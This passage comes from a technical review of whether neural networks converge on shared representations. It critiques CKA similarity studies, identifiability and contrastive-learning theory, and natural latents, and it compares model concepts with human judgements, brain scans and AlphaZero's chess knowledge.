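| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The models were much more alike before the decision layer than after it. They were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. This fits poorly with the Platonic representation hypothesis, since one would expect models to agree most where they have reality right. This tendency was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but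 they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about the correctness of their answers, and whether they use it. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be right, then applied the probe to another model. It was 66 per cent accurate, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. They then edited the models' activations to remove the directions that the probe relied on. Only 1.5 per cent of answers changed on problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent on a larger set that at least ten had solved. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it.

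### Do the findings hold up?

The similarity scores need care, because raw CKA rises with the width of a network when there are few inputs. There are only 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, while each activation vector has thousands of entries. Usama and Chang mention the problem and say that centring the activations and checking neighbour overlap reduce it, but centring is already part of CKA and doesn't remove this bias. They didn't use the version of CKA that corrects for small samples, or re-pair the inputs at random to find the score expected by chance.

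A rough calculation shows which results are at risk. If two unrelated networks spread their activations evenly over D directions, their CKA on n inputs is about

D / (D + n)

With 2,000 evenly spread directions and 201 problems, the chance level is 0.91, which is higher than the score for the hard problems. Real activations are less evenly spread, so their chance level is lower, but nobody knows how much lower for these models. The same problem may affect the study's CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, because with only five inputs almost any two wide networks would get a high score.

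The difference between hard and easy problems is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the two groups are nearly the same size. By this formula, the difference in size accounts for less than 0.03 of the 0.067 gap. Neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of only about 0.02 here, shows the same pattern. The results for separate subjects are less reliable, because each set of 200 problems is divided into still smaller groups. With 100 directions, the chance level would be 0.77 for a group of 30 problems and 0.56 for a group of 80. That difference is larger than any gap Usama and Chang report for a subject, including the reversal in mathematics.

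Inflated scores probably can't explain the drop after the decision layer. For null calibration to remove the drop entirely, the chance level would have to be about 0.83 before the decision and zero after it. If the comparison used all 800 problems, a chance level of 0.83 would, by the formula, require about 3,850 evenly used directions, more than the 3,584 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, one of the larger models in the study.

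More seriously, the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers. If these layers come after the decision, it is hard to see how the average there could be 0.274, and Usama and Chang don't reconcile the two figures. A few very large activations might also have lowered the score, since clipping them can reverse a trend in CKA. And because every activation comes from the prompt, before the models had generated anything, the study doesn't directly measure what Usama and Chang call a "generation gap".

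The comparison with untrained networks is more reliable, because neighbour overlap gives the same result. This is probably because even an untrained transformer gives similar vectors to prompts that share wording or layout, and training replaces some of this superficial agreement with distinctions that vary between models. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing, or that either has learned anything. When Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained layers into a working network, the layers failed, which is a good reason to prefer tests that move representations between models.

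The evidence that models don't use shared information is the weakest part of the study. The probe beats the simple guess by only about three points, and it may be detecting a problem's subject or difficulty, which would help predict any model's success. It's also unclear how Usama and Chang moved a probe between models of different widths. A probe for Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights, so it can't be applied directly to the 3,584 activations of Gemma-2-9B. The flip rate of 1.5 per cent comes from only five problems, so even if they tested all 14 models, only about one answer in 70 changed.

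The 5.5 per cent figure is better supported, since it comes from 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. But the researchers report no comparison with removing random directions, and a low rate would be unsurprising anyway. A direction that tracks whether an answer is likely to be right could be a by-product of working out the answer. Removing it would then leave the answer unchanged. That need not be true of a direction for dogs or for German, and the steering experiments show that models do respond to some shared directions.

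If the drop after the decision layer is real, language models represent a problem in similar ways but use those representations differently. A researcher could then reuse a list of concepts from one model in another, but would have to work out how each model uses them to reach an answer. Usama and Chang compare this to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species while the systems for planning and action differ.

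Usama and Chang also cite stitching as support, on the grounds that it fails at late layers. Bansal and colleagues did find this for networks trained on cruder or noisier labels, but they could join networks trained on the same task at every layer. Chen and colleagues stitched two Gemma-2 models, both in Usama and Chang's sample, about three quarters of the way up. At that depth, the larger model's lower layers could still feed the smaller one with only an 8 per cent rise in loss. However, the two models are closely related, and predicting ordinary text is easier than solving a science problem. Stitching unrelated models after the decision layer, and testing them on the same 800 problems, would show whether the later layers are really incompatible or only look different when measured with CKA.

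## Explanations of why representations would converge

Some steering vectors and probes work in models other than the one they came from, but we can't tell from this whether the world, the training data or the networks' common design made the models alike. The proposed explanations, some of them backed by theorems, differ in how much they attribute to each cause.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

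Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that would make networks more alike as they grow. One is the number of tasks a network must perform, because each task rules out some representations. A network trained only to distinguish dogs from trucks could do so by detecting wheels. If it must also distinguish dogs from wolves and recognise breeds, detecting wheels is no longer enough, and fewer representations work for all the tasks. Predicting the next word of any text on the web amounts to a very large number of tasks.

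Capacity matters if there is a single best representation. Small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different substitutes, while larger ones can come close to it even if their designs differ. The remaining pressure is simplicity. Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks tend toward simple solutions, and more strongly as they get bigger, which would make a very large network less likely to detect dogs in its own needlessly elaborate way. Some of this bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and some from the training process itself.

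These pressures are plausible, but they don't guarantee that networks will reach the same representations. A set of possible solutions can shrink and still contain very different ones, as with the small networks that all learned to combine the elements of a group but used different matrices. What counts as simple also depends on the architecture, so a bias towards simplicity could make networks of one design agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, add that the three pressures would explain why agreement grows, but not why there is any shared structure to begin with.

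### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues argue for the shared structure using an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera or a writer records each event one-to-one, so the same event always gives the same record and no two events share a record. A learner receives pairs of records and has to tell whether the two records in each pair come from nearby moments (a positive pair) or were drawn independently (a negative pair). This is contrastive learning, a common way to train image models.

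1. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be their separate probabilities. If a fraction q of the training pairs are positive, the odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are q · P(a, b) to (1 − q) · P(a)P(b).
2. The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a, b) + c, where c = log[q/(1 − q)] and

   PMI(a, b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive if events a and b occur together more often than chance, and negative if they do so less often. The learner uses the inner product of its vectors for a and b to estimate the log odds. With unlimited data and perfect training, ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c, where c is a constant. One-to-one recording doesn't change how often events occur together, so photographs of a and b have the same PMI as sentences about them. A vision learner and a language learner therefore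 end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant. If the constants also match, one set of vectors is a rotated or reflected copy of the other.

Suppose the world has four events, sightings of a dog, a cat, a truck and a car, each with probability 1/4. Any particular pair would then occur by chance 1/16 of the time. The table uses base-2 logarithms and assumes two positive training pairs for every negative one, which makes c = 1.

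| Pair | Probability | Relative to chance | PMI | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same event twice | 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and cat, or truck and car | 1/16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An animal and a vehicle | 1/32 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |

Vectors of length √2 have these inner products if the vectors for dog and cat are 60° apart, those for truck and car are 60° apart, and both animal vectors are at right angles to both vehicle vectors. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on words would both learn this arrangement.

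Some tables of numbers can't come from vectors in this way. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if events are much more likely to recur than to occur with one another, and if all pairs of different events are about equally common. The four events here don't meet these requirements but still have suitable vectors, so the requirements are stricter than necessary, as Huh and colleagues suspected.

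### When a language merges two events

Now suppose the language has only one word, "pet", for both dogs and cats. The word has probability 1/2, and a pet accompanies a pet with probability 3/8. That is 1.5 times the chance rate of 1/4, so the PMI is about 0.58. The vision model still has a PMI of 1 for two dogs and 0 for a dog and a cat. The language model has only one vector for the two animals, so its PMI is 0.58 in both cases, and adding a constant can't make the kernels match.

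The models still match on how animals relate to vehicles, since the PMI of "pet" and "truck" is still −1. But this is only because dogs and cats are equally likely to appear near trucks in this example. If cats often appeared near trucks and dogs never did, the PMI of "pet" and "truck" would be an intermediate value that was wrong for both animals. A lossy observation therefore erases the distinction between the things it merges, and can blur other distinctions too.

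The one-to-one assumption also fails when the same event can produce many different photographs. This failure matters less, because the variation cancels out of the PMI if it is independent between the two photographs in a pair. In practice, though, photographs taken close together share lighting and a camera, so an image model's training data contains patterns of co-occurrence that a language model's does not.

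The derivation also doesn't cover the language models that Huh and colleagues compared with vision models, because those learned to predict the next token rather than to classify pairs. It also implies that the two kernels should match for distant items as well as near ones, but the best evidence that image and text models are becoming more alike concerns only neighbours.

### Colours in pictures and words

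As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues compared colours in images and language. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of colours. They treated each colour as a bare symbol, so the calculation used no information about which colours look alike, and then found the three-dimensional layout that best fitted the results. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences, ran them through two language models, and laid out the resulting vectors in the same way. All the layouts resembled CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people.

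The evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures, with no measure of how well they match. Colour is also a favourable case because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same smoothly shaded surface, so similar colours occur together almost automatically. The study shows that co-occurrence alone can recover something like human colour similarity from two kinds of data. It can't show that this similarity comes from the world rather than from human vision, because cameras are designed to suit human eyes.

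### Models that make the same predictions

Identifiability theory concerns how far a model's predictions determine its representation, and it covers next-token prediction. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives the basic result for a broad family of models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that result still holds when the predictions differ slightly.

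In these models the last layer turns an input x into a vector f(x), and each possible token y has a vector g(y) of its own. The probability of y is proportional to the exponential of f(x) · g(y). If we compare y with some reference token y₀, we get

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The predictions fix the left-hand side. If f(x) has M entries, and M of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we have M equations for M unknowns and can solve for f(x). A second model with the same predictions has the same left-hand sides but its own token vectors. Solving both sets of equations gives f(x) = A f′(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every input.

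The main assumption, the diversity condition, is that the vectors span the whole space. Language models should meet it easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The two models can have different architectures, but their last layers must have the same width.

If a linear probe can find "dog" in one model's last layer, a corresponding probe can find it in the other's. But the linear map A may stretch some directions more than others, so distances and nearest neighbours can still differ between the models. Identical predictions therefore guarantee that probes carry over, but not that mKNN or CKA scores will be high. The result doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing and steering.

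Real models never make exactly the same predictions. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close by this measure even when no linear map relates their representations.

1. Arrange the inputs in clusters around a circle, one cluster for each label, with the label's vector pointing towards its cluster.
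2. For the second model, shuffle the clusters into a different order and move the label vectors with them.
3. Lengthen all the label vectors.

As the vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the correct label, so their predictions nearly coincide. But trucks might still lie next to ships in one model and next to horses in the other. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, stayed at about 0.001. The models differ in the tiny probabilities they give to wrong labels. Changing the probability that a photograph of a cat shows a truck from one in a million to one in a billion hardly affects the divergence, but it changes where trucks lie relative to cats.

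Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers with almost the same test loss. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier and between cars and horses in the other. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1 and their representations had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten categories. In separate experiments with artificial data, wider networks were more alike, which fits the idea that capacity promotes convergence.

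Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that if two models' logits are close enough on average, their representations are nearly linear copies of each other. A logit is the raw score f(x) · g(y), before the model converts it into a probability. A concept that a linear probe can read in one model is then almost as readable in the other. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no token's probability is too close to zero. Even in the best case, with 50,000 equally likely tokens, the paper's bound multiplies the divergence by about 23 million, which makes the bound useless in practice.

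In another test, they trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of bird along with attributes such as crest colour, then trained students to imitate its predictions. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities recognised the birds well, but linear probes for the attributes did little better than the 3 per cent expected from guessing. Students trained instead with one of the two losses that match logits had probe accuracy within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on a task while only one of them has a concept that a linear probe can find. If language models share such concepts, the fact that they predict well can't fully explain why.

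### What training leaves open

Shi and colleagues prove that even unlimited data may not determine the geometry of a network's representations. Their first case is a linear autoencoder, which multiplies an input x by a matrix E to get a representation, then by a matrix W to reconstruct the input as WEx. If V is any invertible matrix, we can replace E with VE and W with WV⁻¹. The reconstruction is the same, but the representation may be stretched.

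When training uses very small steps, EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its value from the random start, so the starting weights determine how stretched the final representation is. Weight decay removes this dependence by favouring the same stretching in every run. In the experiments, none of 48 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, whatever the amount of data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. The runs used the same subspace with or without weight decay, so any differences were in how they arranged the same information.

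The theorem applies only partly to ordinary networks. Shi and colleagues trained image networks on 250,000 pictures without weight decay and found, contrary to their prediction, that all 96 pairs of networks agreed on which pictures were neighbours.

Their other theorem compares two contrastive training objectives in an idealised world with finitely many inputs. With InfoNCE, a standard objective, the inner products follow PMI. With the spectral contrastive loss, they follow the co-occurrence ratio without the logarithm. For the four events above, the values would be 2, 1 and 1/2 instead of 1, 0 and −1. Models trained on the two objectives rank the pairs in the same order but space them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, two such models will give the same result for every comparison of distances, including which inputs are nearest neighbours, while their CKA stays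 below 1.

Different objectives must change more than the spacing between inputs. A change in spacing alone would explain why real models agree more about neighbours than about distances, but the evidence is against it. Even in the idealised world, the learners needed about 17 billion examples to agree reliably on the order of all distances among eight inputs. In trained image networks, all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbours. Replacing a straight-line fit with any order-preserving curve removed only about 15 per cent of the remaining mismatch.

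### A hidden hierarchy in the data

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, offer an explanation that doesn't need one-to-one observations. They assume that sentences have a hidden hierarchy whose upper, abstract levels are common to all languages, while the lower levels, such as vocabulary and local grammar, differ. They built pairs of artificial languages with this structure. Each sentence starts from one abstract symbol, which expands into two, then four, and so on to sixteen words. A sentence and its translation share the upper expansions but use different rules and symbols at the lower levels.

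An ideal reader predicts the next word by working up from the words seen so far to the abstract symbols, then back down. This suggests that translations should be represented most similarly in a network's middle layers, and Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers. The pattern also appeared when they trained a separate network on each language, so that the networks had no words in common. Similarity increased with the number of levels the languages shared and with the amount of training data.

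In a single network trained on two languages, a probe fitted to one language worked on the other only if the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, adding data made the geometry of the two languages' representations more similar but never gave them common directions.

The theory also led to the new prediction that subtracting from each layer whatever the previous layer can linearly predict should expose the more abstract part, because each layer carries forward low-level details from the one before. When Doshi and colleagues did this in two pretrained language models, the representations of English sentences became more similar to those of their Polish and Romanian translations across most layers.

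The result from Doshi and colleagues is good evidence that shared structure in the data is enough to produce convergence, even when the data have no surface features in common. But they built the shared structure into the data themselves, and all their networks had the same design. In real languages, the upper levels might reflect the world or how people choose to talk about it.

### Natural latents

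Wentworth and David Lorell start from agents instead of networks. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent's latent must be translatable into the other's.

Imagine filming two separate patches on the rim of a car wheel, and call the films X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

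- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The wheel's motion roughly meets both conditions. We can work it out from either film, and once we have accounted for it, the scratches on one patch give no information about the scratches on the other.

Suppose that Alice's latent satisfies mediation and Bob's satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent is then a function of Alice's. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Bob can compute his latent from either film and always gets the same answer. Once Alice's latent is fixed, the two films are independent, and two independent quantities are guaranteed to match only if neither varies. So fixing Alice's latent also fixes Bob's. If both latents meet both conditions, each can be translated into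 the other. A version of the theorem holds when the conditions hold only approximately.

The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions and divide their observations into the same parts. It also assumes that a natural latent exists, which is a strong requirement. In the four-event world, "animal or vehicle" fails the redundancy condition for a pair of nearby events, because an animal appears with a vehicle a quarter of the time, even though it seems like an obvious shared concept. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone looking for a natural latent inside a network would still have to find out how the network encodes it. For example, the shuffled clusters of Nielsen and colleagues have an exact translation, from each cluster to its counterpart, but no linear probe could rely on it.

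### Rival causes

The arguments so far explain convergence mainly by structure in the networks' training data. They leave open where that structure comes from and whether the networks' shared design also contributes to convergence.

Networks may converge simply because they share data and design. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and nearly all of them are transformers. The training recipe can matter too, as the effect of weight decay on autoencoders shows. Ramidi and Scharp point out that some methods for learning word vectors in effect factorise a table of which words occur together, and that contrastive losses spread vectors over a sphere. Either could make separately trained networks easier to map onto one another. The results with artificial languages show that networks can converge without common text, but nobody has shown that they would converge without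 a common training recipe.

Ramidi and Scharp's representational alignment hypothesis is that text, images, sound and brain recordings share a common structure. They favour human experience as the cause. Things that occur together in our experience also occur together in what we write and photograph, so models trained on text or images learn the same patterns.

They reject the Platonic hypothesis, which they read as a claim about the fundamental level of reality. The word "dragon" lies near words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, though there are no dragons to observe. Words such as "hot" may describe our reactions more than the world, since the same water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other.

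This is a good objection to the strong interpretation, but Huh and colleagues may not need that interpretation. They allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, even if it has no further physical meaning. A mention of a dragon could count as an event, and the PMI argument would still apply. The shared statistics would then describe human culture as well as physical reality, so we'd have less reason to expect a system with very different data to share them.

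A third possible explanation, the convergent abstraction hypothesis of May 2026, attributes convergence to shared selection pressures. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, and two networks might similarly share a concept because both have to do the same jobs. Researchers add to this selection when they keep the designs that do best on popular tests. The explanation resembles the argument from many tasks, but it depends on which tasks the networks do as well as how many. Systems with different jobs could therefore form different concepts of the same world.

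The categories a network learns can depend on its sensors and goals. A colour camera reduces the visible spectrum to three numbers, so two lights with different spectra can produce identical pixels. A camera with other sensors would tell them apart, and a network trained on its pictures might have different colour categories. A machine that picks ripe tomatoes needs a boundary between green and red, while one that only counts tomatoes doesn't. Ramidi and Scharp make the point about sensors more broadly, noting that photographs omit infrared and ultraviolet light, compression discards details that people seldom notice, and audio equipment covers the range of human hearing.

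The reply is that colour depends unusually heavily on one kind of sensor. A tomato also has a shape, a weight and a smell, so very different instruments could detect it, as the redundancy condition requires. We should therefore expect more agreement about tomatoes and dogs than about the boundary between green and blue. That seems right, but it supports convergence only for concepts that many kinds of sensor can detect, and a system may still ignore such a concept if it has no use for it.

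### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ in which change to the training should reduce convergence most.

| Main cause | Change that should reduce convergence |
|---|---|
| Shared training data | Train each model on separate records of the same environment |
| Shared design | Use unrelated architectures and training objectives |
| Human experience | Use recordings that no person framed, selected or described |
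| Shared selection pressures | Give the models different tasks in the same environment |
| Structure of the world | Change the environment and leave everything else alone |

Ramidi and Scharp suggest running such tests by generating images, sounds and text from a simulated world whose underlying factors the researchers know. Researchers could then vary one row of the table at a time. If models still agreed after the records, the design, the human involvement and the tasks had all been changed together, that would be the strongest evidence that the world causes the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp also propose comparing models trained on data from different cultures, and comparing human-centred models with recordings from other primates.

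Models of matter are the closest existing test of the human-experience explanation, because atomic coordinates depend little on human senses. The results so far conflict. Shi and colleagues note that the study of 59 scientific models found strong alignment between two model families, Orb-v3 and MACE, using features averaged over whole structures. Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between the nearest neighbours in Orb-v3's representations and those in a group of models that included MACE. The two studies used different data and measures, so Shi and colleagues recommend running both comparisons on the same samples.

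## Whether the shared features are human concepts

Similarity scores, matched features and steering vectors taken from one model and used in another are evidence that models resemble one another. But models that closely resemble one another can still categorise things differently from people, and many could share a feature that nobody would recognise, as with the Fourier method for modular addition. To find out whether the shared features are human concepts, researchers have compared models with people's similarity judgements, brain scans and human knowledge of chess.

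### Picking the odd one out

In a common psychological test, a person looks at three pictures, say a dog, a horse and a truck, and picks the one least like the others. A public collection called THINGS contains 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. Researchers use the choices to give each object a short list of numbers, mostly zeros and never negative. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that people will pair i with j and reject k is

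exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose the only two dimensions are animals and transport, and that the dog is (2, 0), the horse (1, 1) and the truck (0, 2). The formula predicts that 47 per cent of people will pick the truck as the odd one out, 47 per cent the dog and 6 per cent the horse. People disagree about real triplets too, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* puts that limit at about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

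Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared the human choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which processed only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also processed images. They derived 66 dimensions for each. In Ramidi and Scharp's summary, the models' dimensions were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones. The models' dimensions also aligned with activity in brain areas that specialise in faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models matched people's choices better than other models did.

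The dimensions are readable partly because of the method, which requires mostly zeros and no negative numbers, in part to make the results interpretable. People and models also differ more when the model learns only from images. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar analysis to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The analysis used 20 million choices computed from the model's activations and produced 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

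The human and network tables of similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55, so either one accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the other. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classed most of the human ones as semantic, such as "food-related". They classed more of the network's dimensions as visual, such as "round", or as a mixture of visual and semantic. Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in other networks, though it was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as images.

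Further training can narrow the gap. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a model trained on the THINGS judgements that reached 61.7 per cent accuracy, close to the ceiling. When the researchers trained other vision models to imitate it, their performance on the THINGS tests rose by 21 to 74 per cent in relative terms. Ordinary training had therefore left much of the structure of human similarity judgements unlearned, or at least hard to read from the models' activations.

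A model may also match people on one task but not on another. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities estimated from GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in those estimated from people's choices. But GPT-3's similarity ratings for pairs of objects accounted for less than half of the variation in similarities based on its own odd-one-out choices and its lists of objects' features. Newer models may be more consistent, but the result is a reason to test a supposed concept in more than one way.

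### Predicting brain scans

Brain scans allow a comparison that doesn't depend on people's choices in a task. Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

1. A person reads or listens to a text in the scanner, and a language model processes the same text.
2. Researchers fit a linear map from the model's activations to the activity at each point in the brain.
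3. They use the map to predict brain activity, and report the correlation between prediction and measurement as the "brain score".

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies to test an implication of the Platonic representation hypothesis. If capable models converge on a representation of reality, and the brain has one too, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like the brain. The factors they examined were model size and competence, the range of training tasks, and the number of modalities.

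The evidence on model size is mixed. Richard Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size. But larger models usually have more neurons per layer, which gives the linear map more inputs. Yi-Chien Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, came close to the maximum score, and that better text prediction beyond that point did not raise the score further.

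López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support a link between brain scores and a model's size and competence, although neither fully explains the scores. That seems a little generous, since the study that controlled most directly for width found little or no benefit from size. The results on training tasks also conflict. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow many kinds of instruction raised brain scores by an average of 6 per cent, whereas Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit between models of equal size. Training on several modalities raised scores more reliably, especially in brain areas involved in language and other high-level processing.

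A high brain score doesn't identify a shared concept, because the map from a model's activations to brain activity can use any mixture of information in the activations. Maria Ryskina and colleagues found places in the brain that respond consistently to the same concept across modalities. Language models predicted activity there well, whether or not they had been trained on images. This is better evidence for shared concepts than a high brain score alone, though a researcher would still have to find the corresponding features in the models.

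### Chess without human games

Language models and image classifiers learn from material that people made, so they could pick up human concepts from people instead of from the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero avoids much of this problem because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It still became stronger than any human player. It combines a network that suggests moves and predicts the game's result with a search through possible continuations.

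McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for more than a hundred human chess concepts. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player is in check, to more complicated ones, such as king safety, which the conventional chess program Stockfish calculates by formula. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games and tested them at every layer of the network and at many points in its training. They then compared the results with those from probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

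Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either baseline. They typically became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and the probes' accuracy usually stopped rising by the tenth of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's estimate of the game's result from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the weights in this prediction had settled near the values people give the pieces, such as nine pawns for a queen.

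This is some of the best evidence that a system can reach human concepts without learning them from people. It's also a favourable case, because the rules of chess determine what each piece can do, and AlphaZero and human players both play to win. We should expect less agreement where the environment leaves more choices open, and even chess leaves some. At one point in the Ruy Lopez opening, many players consider two replies equally good. Two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while two others strongly favoured the alternative.

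The match with human concepts also weakened in places as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network, and so did its measure of material (the total value of the pieces) in the later layers. When the researchers divided the activations into factors without using human concepts, most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts were readable with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but accuracy could also fall because a network discards information about a concept after using it to choose a move.

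### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves, since these are likely to involve advanced ideas.
2. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero chooses with inferior ones that it considered. Look for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z is higher along the chosen continuation, where z is the activation vector at each step.
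3. Use example positions to teach the concept to an earlier version of the network, and keep the concept only if the student then does better on new examples.
4. Keep the concept only if its direction is easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 per cent. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

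| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

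It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Ruling this out would have required some players to study unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the same test. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks, which improved much more when trained on examples of the concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

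One puzzle shows what a new concept might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, and a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called another move from the same concept useful but "not natural". (Naturalness is a reflective concept, since it depends partly on the player's own habits.)

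If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, a model's concepts can be unfamiliar to people and still be learnable. But the study can't show how many of the model's concepts people are unable to learn, because the researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach to a weaker network.

### How a feature gets its name

Schut and colleagues found their concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and pointed out that any description will resemble ideas we already have words for. Features in other networks have the same problem. People or language models usually name a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly. If these have nothing obvious in common, the feature may go unnamed, even if it is important to the network.

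Even when people can name a dimension, the name can be wrong. Mahner and colleagues asked 12 people to label each of VGG-16's dimensions from a grid of 30 photographs, with the highest-scoring at the top. They then checked the labels by mapping which parts of a photograph influenced a dimension, generating images to maximise it, and editing colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three checks largely supported the labels. But when they compared the network's "animal" dimension with the human one, they found that the network's dimension gave some animals very low scores and gave high scores to cages and mesh. Perhaps the dimension reflected the settings in which people photograph animals.

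The dimensions behind human similarity judgements can be ambiguous too. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for 66 such dimensions, including "wood-related or brown" and "coarse pattern or many things". If most wooden objects in a collection are brown, the strongest examples can't show which of the two properties matters.

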